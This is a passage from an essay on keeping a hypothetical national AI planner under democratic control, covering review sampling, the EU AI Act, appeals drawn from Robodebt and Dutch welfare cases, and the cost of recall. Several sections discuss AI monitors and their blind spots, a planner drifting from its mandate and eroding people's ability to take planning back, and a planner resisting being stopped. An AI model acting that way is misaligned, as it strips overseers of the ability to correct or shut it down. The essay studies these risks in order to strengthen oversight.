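If one decision in 1,000 is bad and reviewers recognise every bad decision they read, the chance that they find at least one among *n* decisions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If they recognise only a fifth of bad decisions, roughly the rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each decision has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a bad one that they recognise, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.9998ⁿ.

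| Decisions reviewed | Chance of finding a bad one if reviewers recognise them all | Chance if they recognise a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 45% |
| 15,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Reviewers who recognise only a fifth of bad decisions have to read five times as many decisions to do as well as perfect reviewers. They are also easily reassured when they find nothing wrong. If perfect reviewers read 3,000 decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that at most 1 in 1,000 is bad, or 200 a year. If the poor reviewers find nothing wrong in the same number, they can be equally confident only that at most 1 in 200 is bad, or 1,000 a year.

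A random sample of 3,000 decisions would contain about three of the 200 bad ones, and finding those three doesn't correct the rest. Three may still be enough if the bad decisions share a cause. Suppose the planner keeps giving families flats that are too small because it doesn't count grandparents. Fixing this would help every such family, including the ones nobody reviewed. Sampling is much worse at catching one-off disasters. If only one of the year's decisions would be catastrophic, the sample has a 1.5 percent chance of including it.

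The country could instead pay people to review every decision. At two hours each, this would take 400,000 hours a year, or about 250 full-time staff, which a country of ten million people could afford. But if the staff recognised a fifth of bad decisions, they would catch only 40 of the 200. If they also wrongly overrode 1 percent of the good decisions, they would spoil about 2,000.

### Could other AI systems do the checking?

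An AI reviewer could read all 200,000 decisions without getting tired. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar practice: AI developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down.

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 80 percent of bad decisions and 1 percent of good ones. That would be 160 bad decisions and about 2,000 good ones. Three people could examine all of these in a year, and would have a chance to correct four times as many bad decisions as the 250 staff caught. However, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, and people who dismiss false alarms all day may start to dismiss correct flags too.

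A second AI reviewer might catch some of the 40 bad decisions that got past the first one. It would miss only 8 of them if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's, but all 40 if it had the same blind spots. Buying the reviewers from different companies should reduce shared blind spots but probably not eliminate them, since competing companies train their models on much of the same text.

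Somebody also has to check the AI reviewers. Inspectors could slip 100 decisions they knew were bad into the ones a reviewer checks and count how many it flagged. If the reviewer couldn't tell which decisions were planted, this would measure how well it caught the kinds of mistakes inspectors could think of. The test might become harder to run. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

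Even an AI reviewer that passed every test would need a standard to judge by. If it interpreted "fairly" the same way the planner did, it would approve every decision that followed from that interpretation. AI reviewers could therefore do much of the searching for errors, but people would still have to decide what counts as an error.

### Why people need reasons as well as accuracy

Even if the reviewers corrected every bad decision, the philosopher Seth Lazar would say that something might still be missing. In his essay "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", he argues that power must be in the right hands and used properly, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that both are true. They can't do that unless the powerful explain their decisions.

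Lazar argues that at least some of these explanations are owed to the whole political community. The farmer may mainly want to know why the planner picked her field, and the answer is that it drains best. A citizen who owns no land has as much right as she does to know why the planner builds on fields instead of adding storeys in the cities, and who gave it the authority to choose.

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari made a similar argument about public authorities in 2022. They start from a theory on which officials' decisions are democratically legitimate only if they serve the democratic lawmaker's aims and rest on reasons that fit those aims, and if the public has access to those reasons. A system that finds statistical patterns might produce exactly what parliament wanted and still not meet these conditions, because a pattern is not a reason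 that anybody can assess.

They don't rule out machine learning in government. They care whether the system replaces decisions that used to come with reasons, and whether the institutions around it still give reasons. An official who consults a flood forecast and then writes her own case for a site would satisfy them more easily than one who forwards the planner's choice.

An AI planner based on a language model could write out a case too, probably a better-written one, and that could make people less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that users mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for signs of accuracy. Citizens would need someone to check that the published reasons were the ones that actually determined the plan.

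Publishing reasons can also be costly. If the planner announced which sixty fields it was considering, speculators could buy them before the state did. The planner could avoid most of this by publishing its criteria before the purchase and its comparison of the fields afterwards. A harder problem is that few people may be able to follow the reasons for some good plans. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI systems must not become more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. A country that agreed would sometimes have to choose a slightly worse planner that its people could understand.

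An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because a country could keep a working one long after its citizens had lost track of what the planner was doing and why. For Rost, legitimacy requires reasons that people can understand and accept. In his own ratings of existing arrangements, legitimacy is strained more consistently than the ability to correct or stop a system.

### What laws and governments require

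The best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its recommendations, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people from their faces at a distance, two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

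The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not help much. The bankers and recruiters in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues knew their system was biased, yet followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Article 14 is also meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to determine who sets a society's goals. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers software that keeps the electricity supply safe or decides who qualifies for benefits, but it doesn't obviously cover an AI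 planner that decides how much of the budget should go to housing. An official might therefore be able to stop the software that protects the grid but have no say in how a planner weighs a child's health against a pensioner's.

In a statement on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree on a broader principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. His government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

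Taken literally, "always" would rule out any AI whose decisions are final. It would apparently also rule out Plan A's guardian of the nuclear missiles, since that AI is supposed to refuse orders from human leaders who attempt a coup. But a principle that humans must be in control doesn't specify which humans, so a dictator who could switch off an AI planner would satisfy it, as would the thousand shareholders who write a mandate for everyone else.

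Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a similar complaint about European and American regulation. They argue that Europe relies on rights and procedures while America lets each state experiment, and that neither approach settles who authorised the algorithms to govern. In their view, power is legitimate if the people under it have authorised it, the law limits it, and it answers to those it affects. They would also let local institutions, such as tenant councils, refuse algorithmic tools within their domains. This could protect the farmer's village from a plan its residents hated, but if every village refused, families in the city might wait longer for homes.

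### Giving the public the final say

If the public should have authority over the planner's goals, a way to measure that authority would help. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels", which track how far a body that could decide alone, such as a company or a ministry, has handed its power to a democratic process. In many of the paper's examples, that process is an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who study and discuss a question before deciding.

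Suppose the ministry that runs the AI planner has to tell it how much a year of a child's health should count compared with a year of a pensioner's.

- At level 0, the ministry decides alone.
- At level 1, it asks an assembly for recommendations and interprets them as it likes.
- At level 2, the assembly writes the actual rule, which takes effect unless the ministry amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance.
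- At level 3, the ministry has no veto, as long as the rule is lawful, practicable and within the question it set.
- At level 4, the ministry no longer chooses when to ask. Certain events, such as an update to the planner, start a binding process automatically.
- At level 5, democratic institutions also decide how and when such processes take place, with checks on one another.

Many existing experiments are near the bottom of this scale. Ovadya and colleagues think that Anthropic's 2023 attempt to train a model on principles from the public arguably reached level 1, because it informed the company's work. They add that Anthropic later used one of those principles to train a model it released.

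Level 4 matters a great deal for an AI planner because at level 3, although the public's decisions are binding, the ministry could avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking the question. An automatic trigger removes that option, provided the planner doesn't control the trigger either. The law could require an assembly or a parliamentary debate whenever the planner changed how it weighed one group's interests against another's, or whenever 20,000 citizens asked for one. Auditors would have to look for changes the planner had failed to report.

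A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit everyone to a poorly made decision if the participants are uninformed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. An assembly of 150 people also leaves out nearly all of the ten million, so the farmer may feel no more in control of its decision than of the ministry's. Letting parliament or a referendum overturn the assembly's rule would give her a say without handing the question back to officials.

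The assembly would also need independent information. Its members might spend four weekends on children's and pensioners' health and hear only the planner's account of what each option would cost. Like Shaw and Nave's participants, they would then have no quick way to learn whether the AI's answer was right. They could avoid this by hearing from doctors, economists and a rival AI system, and by writing down their own views before seeing the planner's recommendation.

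## How can people contest a plan that covers everything?

An assembly might decide how much farmland the country should give up for homes. A farmer could accept that total and still think the planner took her field by mistake, because it had tested the drainage of a different one. She needs someone who can review her case and overturn the planner's decision, since another vote on the total wouldn't help her.

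Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that citizens should be both authors and editors of what their government does. As authors they act together, mainly through elections, which make politicians compete to find policies the public has reason to want. As editors they challenge decisions separately, as individuals or groups, when they think those decisions serve a faction and can't be justified by reasons citizens commonly accept. Citizens can't do this editing through elections, because a majority may vote for its own interests at a minority's expense, and insiders may skew policy in their favor out of public view.

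Pettit compares this to a newspaper, where an editor has three kinds of control. She can reject or rewrite an article, reporters write with her reactions in mind, and she shares responsibility even for the articles she leaves alone, since she could have stopped them.

Under an AI planner, citizens would draft much less policy themselves and would need to spend more time revising what the planner drafts. Parliament might debate forty large questions a year while the planner decided everything else. But citizens could hardly share responsibility for thousands of decisions they had never heard of. The planner could also do harm by anticipating their reactions. If it learned that districts with many lawyers cause delays, it might put new homes where people complain less.

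### What an effective challenge needs

A right to challenge a decision is useful only if at least five conditions hold.

- **Notice.** The farmer has to learn of the decision while there is still time to stop it.
- **Reasons.** She has to know why the planner chose her field, or she can't show that it made a mistake.
- **Standing.** The law has to let her bring the challenge, or let a group bring it for her.
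- **An independent forum.** Whoever hears the case must not depend on the planner or on the people who run it.
- **Power to change the outcome.** The forum has to be able to overturn the decision. If the fault lies in a rule, it has to be able to stop the rule for everybody.

Governments have failed to meet these conditions with software much simpler than an AI planner.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

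Dutch parents can apply to the tax office for an advance payment that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013 the office used a risk model, trained on past applications, to select the applications most likely to be wrong. An official reviewed each selected application but could not see why the model had selected it.

The model only chose whom to check. Officials did most of the damage by reading the law very strictly. A mother who had received €9,000 and couldn't document €300 of her own share of the costs might have to repay all €9,000. Fraud investigators also treated every family that used certain childcare agencies as a suspect. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* puts the number of families falsely accused of fraud at more than 20,000.

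These parents had notice, since they received the bills, and they had standing to go to court. But the tax office often didn't give them reasons or tell them which documents were missing. Some later obtained their files, in which officials had blacked out page after page.

The courts were independent of the tax office, but that didn't help, because the highest administrative court agreed with the office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. In August 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families, three years after the tax office stopped their payments. The court abandoned that reading only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax office, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

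### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI in the modern sense, compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If somebody didn't explain a difference, the scheme divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for thirteen fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. If her employer reported the A$26,000 as income for the whole year, the system would average it to A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then count A$13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits and send her a demand for repayment.

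An overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what went wrong. Officials used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand and ask employers for details. The new scheme set out to cover 866,857 possible overpayments, and people had to disprove debts going back up to five years. Many letters went to old addresses. Officials left their division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. The debt notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt.

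People who managed to appeal usually did well. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that the first tier of the appeals tribunal questioned the legal basis of income averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. But the first tier didn't publish these decisions. The department complied in each person's case and went on averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed to the second tier, which usually does publish its decisions. In May 2018, official advice recommended against challenging a decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

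AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) pointed out that the government had neither defended its legal position before the tribunal nor appealed when it lost. The manager of the appeals branch later told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year, so the number alone doesn't seem a very good excuse, although the staff had other work.

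The tribunal could cancel individual debts but not the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, but in 2017 he accepted the departments' assurances after they had contributed a good deal to his report. Two Federal Court cases ended the averaging. In the first, the department recalculated a woman's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. The second ended in a settlement and a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

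The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, more than four years after the first pilots and over two and a half years after a tribunal member found the method unlawful. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. Compensation took longer, with a judge approving A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

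Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Kyrou, a judge, explains that the new one must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and tell ministers about systemic problems. It can make an agency attend a hearing and send an important case to a senior panel, whose decision other members have to consider. He thinks a tribunal with these rules would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. This seems plausible, though a government determined to ignore its own lawyers might have resisted the tribunal for a while too.

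### The SyRI ruling

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different public bodies to flag people for fraud investigations. The records could cover seventeen categories, including work, tax, housing and debts. The state told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI was a "simple decision tree", which gave people points for certain indicators and flagged those whose score passed a threshold. But the state refused to disclose the indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid them, so the court couldn't check the description. The court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

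Individuals could hardly challenge SyRI, because the law didn't require anyone to tell them they had been flagged. A flag could stay on record for two years. Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers therefore challenged the legislation itself, so they didn't have to find a family SyRI had harmed and prove what had happened to them.

The court agreed that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data, but held that the legislation violated the right to private life, largely because neither the people affected nor the court could verify how SyRI worked. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The ruling came six years after the law took effect in January 2014 and less than two years after the case began in March 2018.

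So a court can rule against a system it doesn't understand by holding the secrecy against the government. This worked in the SyRI case because the government could have disclosed more. If nobody could explain an AI planner's reasoning, a court that took the same approach might have to strike down the whole plan or accept a weaker standard. The court would also have to work faster, because the SyRI case took 22 months from summons to judgment, and the planner would make more than 9,000 of its larger decisions in that time.

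### Rights against automated decisions

European law now gives people some rights that the victims of these systems could have used. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

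The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since a government can have an official approve each decision. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The groups that sued over SyRI also invoked Article 22. The court in The Hague found that a SyRI flag significantly affected people, but didn't decide whether the article applied.

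Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People who suffer certain harmful effects from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played in it. The right covers only the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and the main rules for those uses don't start until December 2027. It excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. It also gives people no power to change anything, and Sorota argues that a decision is still imposed even when it is explained.

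Both articles protect a person against a decision about that person. The farmer might use them when the planner takes her field, but the parents of a child in a damp flat probably could not. The planner left insulation out of the plan without making any decision about their child.

Environmental law offers a model for contesting plans. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that most European countries have joined, gives the public a right to take part in preparing plans that affect the environment. Environmental groups can often challenge a decision in court without showing that it harmed them personally. A similar law for AI planners could let a tenants' union challenge the housing plan as a whole.

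### A district that doesn't want the homes

Even with such a law, people would find it hard to contest one part of a plan whose parts depend on each other. Suppose the planner puts 3,000 of the 40,000 homes in a district of 25,000 people, where the only health centre is already full. The new residents would make a tram line worth building, and the tram would let the city close a bus depot and build a hospital on the site. The whole package costs 900 million.

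The district finds that the planner used an old count of the health centre's patients. In an ordinary planning dispute, this error might be enough to stop the homes. Here the planner corrects the count and reruns its calculation, and the original package still comes out best by 4 million. The homes will therefore be built even though the residents were right about the health centre.

The district could propose putting the homes on an old army base across the city. The planner would reply that the base is six kilometres from the tram and that the power company couldn't connect it for two years. The district would then have to redesign the tram, the depot and the hospital to make its proposal work. If the package contains twenty linked choices with two options each, it has over a million possible versions. The district can perhaps afford a consultant to study three of them, while the planner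 can compare a great many.

The law could move this burden to the planner. Once the residents had shown a serious problem, the planner would have to publish the best plan that spared their district. Suppose this plan cost 30 million more and opened the tram a year later. The residents could then argue that the 30 million was worth spending to avoid overloading their health centre. Other citizens could disagree, and neither side would need to design a tram line.

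### When the planner judges its own plan

The residents would still be relying on the planner's figure of 30 million. They would be worse off if the planner also explained the plan to them and a copy of the planner heard their appeal. Even an honest copy might reject the appeal because it used the same forecasts and understood "fairly" the same way. The Dutch parents faced a similar problem with judges who were independent of the tax office but shared its reading of the law.

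The Hague court saw a similar problem in SyRI. A steering group advised on each project, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

AI could still help hear appeals. A family that received a flat with too few bedrooms might prefer a free answer in ten minutes to a hearing in eight months. Software separate from the planner's could give that answer, as long as the family could then appeal to a human tribunal that published its important rulings. The tribunal would also need the power to stop a faulty rule, so that the government couldn't correct the mistake for one family and leave it in place for everyone else.

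### Rival planners

A rival AI planner could check the 30 million. Parliament could buy one from another company, give it the same data as the main planner, and put it under the control of an independent audit office. Any district with a serious objection could ask the rival planner to estimate the cost of an alternative.

Suppose the rival planner estimates that sparing the district would cost only 8 million. The auditors could run each planner on the other's assumptions to find the source of the 22 million difference. Perhaps 7 million comes from different estimates of building costs, which engineers can investigate, and the other 15 million comes from the different values the planners assign to an hour of a commuter's time. How much that hour is worth is partly a value judgment, and it would be a mistake to let either planner settle it.

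The rival planner might overlook the same things as the main planner, and it would be little use if the ministry could withhold data from it. The two might also produce plans too large for anyone to compare. But the district needs only evidence that a workable alternative exists. A rival could provide this even if it were wrong about some things, and much more cheaply than a firm of consultants.

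### AI advocates for objectors

The residents would also need help to make their case. Publicly funded lawyers brought both Federal Court cases that ended income averaging in the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider this work when it next reviewed legal aid funding. It also recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Experts can find mistakes in these, but someone still has to make the legal argument based on them.

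An AI advocate could read the whole housing plan overnight, find the old patient count and draft an appeal for every resident who wanted one. Without public funding, a property developer could afford a better advocate than the tenants could. Public funding could also make the planner less likely to put the homes where people rarely object.

In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) thinks AI could help citizens hold politicians to account. One of his examples is Rosie, a Brazilian program from 2016 that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. His condition is that AI agents must serve the individuals who use them, and AI companies must not bias the information towards particular interests. An advocate built on the same model as the planner might unintentionally fail this condition. It could advise the residents to drop a good argument because it rated the planner's reasons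 highly. Residents should at least be able to choose among advocates from several companies, and to insist on making an argument that their advocate rated as weak.

### Too many objections

If advocates cost little, they could produce more objections than anyone could read. If each of the planner's 5,000 larger judgments drew 2,000 objections, there would be 10 million a year. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take about 1,000 full-time staff.

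Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, has a similar worry about ballot initiatives, which let citizens put a law to a public vote. AI can draft the text, find people to sign and tailor messages to each voter. Altman fears this will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent while weakening the public debate that gives them legitimacy. He imagines a campaign in 2029 in which thousands of invented people, such as worried mothers and retired soldiers, create a false impression of consensus. His proposed safeguards include labels on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

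It would help to judge challenges to a plan by the merits of their arguments, not by how many people make them. Two thousand objections to the homes might contain a dozen distinct arguments, and a tribunal could hear each argument once. The Taiwanese platform vTaiwan, which Sorota describes, already uses machine learning to show where people agree and disagree across thousands of public comments. Similar software might have exposed Robodebt sooner by showing that tribunals had made much the same point in hundreds of separate decisions.

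Whoever groups the objections can also cause one to be overlooked. A neighbour's note that a blocked drain floods the site every March could be filed under "flooding, already considered" when the planner had considered only the river. She should be able to ask a person to review her objection. Charging a fee to object would be a simpler way to reduce the number of objections, but it would discourage poor tenants much more than developers.

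### Citizens' juries

When a challenge is about what is fair, a jury of randomly chosen citizens could decide it. Sorota praises Ireland's citizens' assemblies, whose work led to the referendum that repealed the country's constitutional limits on abortion, but notes that they are slow and expensive. A country couldn't hold one for every objection, but it might manage a few dozen a year for cases where rival planners agree on the facts and differ on values.

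A jury of forty drawn from the ten million would usually include nobody from a district of 25,000. Many jurors would come from places that might get the homes if the district didn't. An ordinary court can exclude jurors who have a stake in the case, but everybody has some stake in a plan that covers everything. That stake may be tiny, since 30 million divided among ten million people is 3 each. The law could keep residents of the few districts next in line for the homes off the jury and give the objecting district time to present its case in person.

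Pettit's *Dispersing Power within the State* rejects the objection that dividing power creates too many points at which somebody can block a decision. The same objection could be made here, since allowing so many challenges might mean that nothing ever gets built. Pettit's comparison with a newspaper suggests one reason the objection fails. An editor can reject an article without stopping the paper from coming out, and citizens who contest a decision similarly get a hearing but can't veto it. If the residents simply didn't want newcomers, the tribunal could dismiss the case quickly. If they objected that the health centre was full, the jury might decide that 30 million was too much to pay for sparing them but order that a second health centre be ready before the first family moved in.

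## When can people really take planning back?

A jury can order a second health centre, but citizens who have lost confidence in the AI planner itself need to be able to dismiss it. Suppose parliament votes on a Monday to end its mandate, and nobody disputes the vote. On Tuesday someone still has to balance the electricity grid, tell hospitals what they can spend and decide whether the builders should carry on with the 40,000 homes.

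### A legal right and a working alternative

Parliament can create a right to withdraw the AI's mandate with one sentence of law, but to use that right, the country needs ministries that can still sign contracts and issue orders, and people who know how to put together a hospital budget. It also needs figures that don't come from the planner. Without them, people can't tell whether the planner is failing, and can't plan without it if it is. The AI also has to accept being stopped.

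Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a legal right to take powers back can be hard to use. The EU treaty lets any member leave. Britain voted to do so in June 2016, left in January 2020 and followed most EU rules until the end of that year. It had not negotiated its own trade deals since joining in 1973, so it had to build a team of negotiators. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has assumed that leaving will make the economy about 4 percent less productive in the long run than staying would have. Most of that loss would come from weaker trade, not from rebuilding ministries, and some economists dispute the figure. But Britain had its own parliament, courts and civil service throughout, and a country that had let an AI plan everything for 47 years might have much less institutional capacity to rely on.

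### How far can the planner drift?

A simple model shows why the cost of taking planning back matters even if nobody ever tries. Let *d* be the yearly loss from the planner's drift, meaning how much less it delivers than it would if it still did what people wanted. Let *c* be the yearly cost of resuming human planning, including the disruption, spread over several years, and whatever people lose because their own plans are worse. Both are percentages of national income. People will take planning back only when *d* is greater than *c*.

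Suppose *c* starts at 1 percent and rises by one point a year. After ten years it is 11 percent, and the planner can drift by up to 11 percent before recall is worthwhile. If national income is 400 billion, that is 44 billion a year, or 4,400 for each of the ten million people.

The cost of recall therefore measures the planner's uncontrolled power. As long as the drift is no more than 11 percent, people can threaten to dismiss the planner, but doing so would hurt them more than putting up with the drift. A benevolent planner might never use this power, but republicans would still say that it has it. Lovett's point that people depend more on a relationship when leaving is harder applies to a whole country as well as to a farmer.

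Gradual drift is especially hard to stop. Suppose the loss grows by 0.9 points a year:

| Year | Loss from drift | Cost of recall | Does recall pay that year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 2% | No |
| 5 | 4.5% | 6% | No |
| 10 | 9% | 11% | No |
| 20 | 18% | 21% | No |

Dismissing the planner never pays off within a single year, even though the country is losing almost a fifth of its income by year 20. People who looked far enough ahead would dismiss the planner in year 1 and accept a cost of 2 percent, but a government facing an election in year 4 has little reason to do so.

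The model also assumes that people can see the drift and that it affects them all alike. If they notice only half of it, the drift can reach 22 percent in year ten before they think recall is worthwhile. The drift could also cost Bloc A, the third of the country that cares most about the greatest need, 12 percent of its income and cost the other two blocs nothing. If the blocs are equally rich, the country as a whole would lose only 4 percent. Bloc A would gain from recall but has only a third of the votes.

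The planner could even make it harder for people to take planning back, as a side effect of saving money. Paying officials to practise work that software already does looks wasteful, and so does keeping a second set of housing data. An AI planner told to "raise well-being fairly" would have a good reason to cut both and spend the money on insulating flats.

### Why the cost might rise

The rise of one point a year is only an assumption, but Kulveit and colleagues describe several forces that would raise the cost. In their account, people influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because firms and governments need their labour and cooperation. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

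Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what those workers want. The effects can begin before AI can do the work well. If people expect software to take over a profession, employers and students stop investing in training for it, which makes software more likely to take over. In the country of ten million, young people might stop studying housing policy as soon as parliament announced the mandate.

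States also depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. AI could also help the police predict protests and stop them early. Pettit treats the people's readiness to resist as the final check on government, but a general strike has little force if nobody needs the strikers' work. Even if parliament kept the right to end the mandate, citizens might lose the means to make it do so. This would be a separate problem from the difficulty of taking planning back.

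Culture might change in ways that weaken people's wish to resist. Ideas used to need people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could become, since an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write and spread ideas without that limit. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI would also have less influence over what their society believes.

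A remedy in one area can make another worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they want, but they rely on a state that has less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, taxing its revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading costlier rules and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

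*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they commonly assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a big assumption, because a country where millions had lost their jobs might elect a government that closed the data centres, or suffer a financial crisis that bankrupted their owners. Either could halt the process while taking planning back was still fairly easy.

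Other critics think aligned AI would solve the problem. Ministers and shareholders want to keep their power, so they would ask their AI systems whether a new arrangement threatened it, and refuse it if so. Defenders of the theory reply that an organisation that waits for humans to think will lose to one that doesn't. The critics answer that an AI could compete just as hard on its owners' behalf and still let them decide in the end what to do with the gains. They may be right, but this would protect whoever owns or commands the AI systems, and most of the ten million could still lose their influence. The objection is therefore a better argument that some humans would stay in charge than that the population as a whole would.

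The comparison with oil states isn't decisive either. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have plenty of political influence, though some of it may come from living among workers who expect to retire one day. The mechanisms seem plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't establish how fast they would operate. The difficulty of recall might rise by a point a year or by a tenth of that.

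### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The little direct evidence on how quickly experts lose skills when they work with AI comes from a narrow area of medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened to the doctors' performance when the software was off.

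A study at four centres in Poland compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those performed without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth.

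The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and season or another trend could explain part of the fall. It also covered only three months in one country, which is limited evidence for a general claim about skill.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. That final rate was not significantly different from the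 starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Norwegian design is closer to a recall because it took the AI away from everyone. But it included few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

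Neither study shows what would happen to planners. The doctors still performed colonoscopies by hand, and the software only pointed things out to them, but officials under an AI planner might stop planning altogether. An institution can also lose skills as people retire, even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose a housing ministry had 1,000 planners, evenly spread over 40-year careers, and stopped hiring when an AI took over the planning. 25 would retire each year. After twenty years 500 would be left, the youngest in mid-career, and none would have planned anything in that time.

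### Will the AI accept being stopped?

Even a country with skilled staff and good data can't resume planning if the AI resists. Anthropic tries to prevent such resistance through training. Claude's constitution gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may object to an order and decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not use illegitimate means, such as deception or sabotage, to keep an appropriate authority from pausing it or stopping what it is doing.

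Obeying a recall may conflict with the good values a planner is supposed to have. Suppose parliament recalls the planner halfway through a programme that would spare thousands of children from asthma. A planner that was sure of its forecasts would think stopping was a mistake, and might be right. It should stop anyway, because people can't yet tell from outside whether an AI that is certain of its own judgment has good values or bad ones. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

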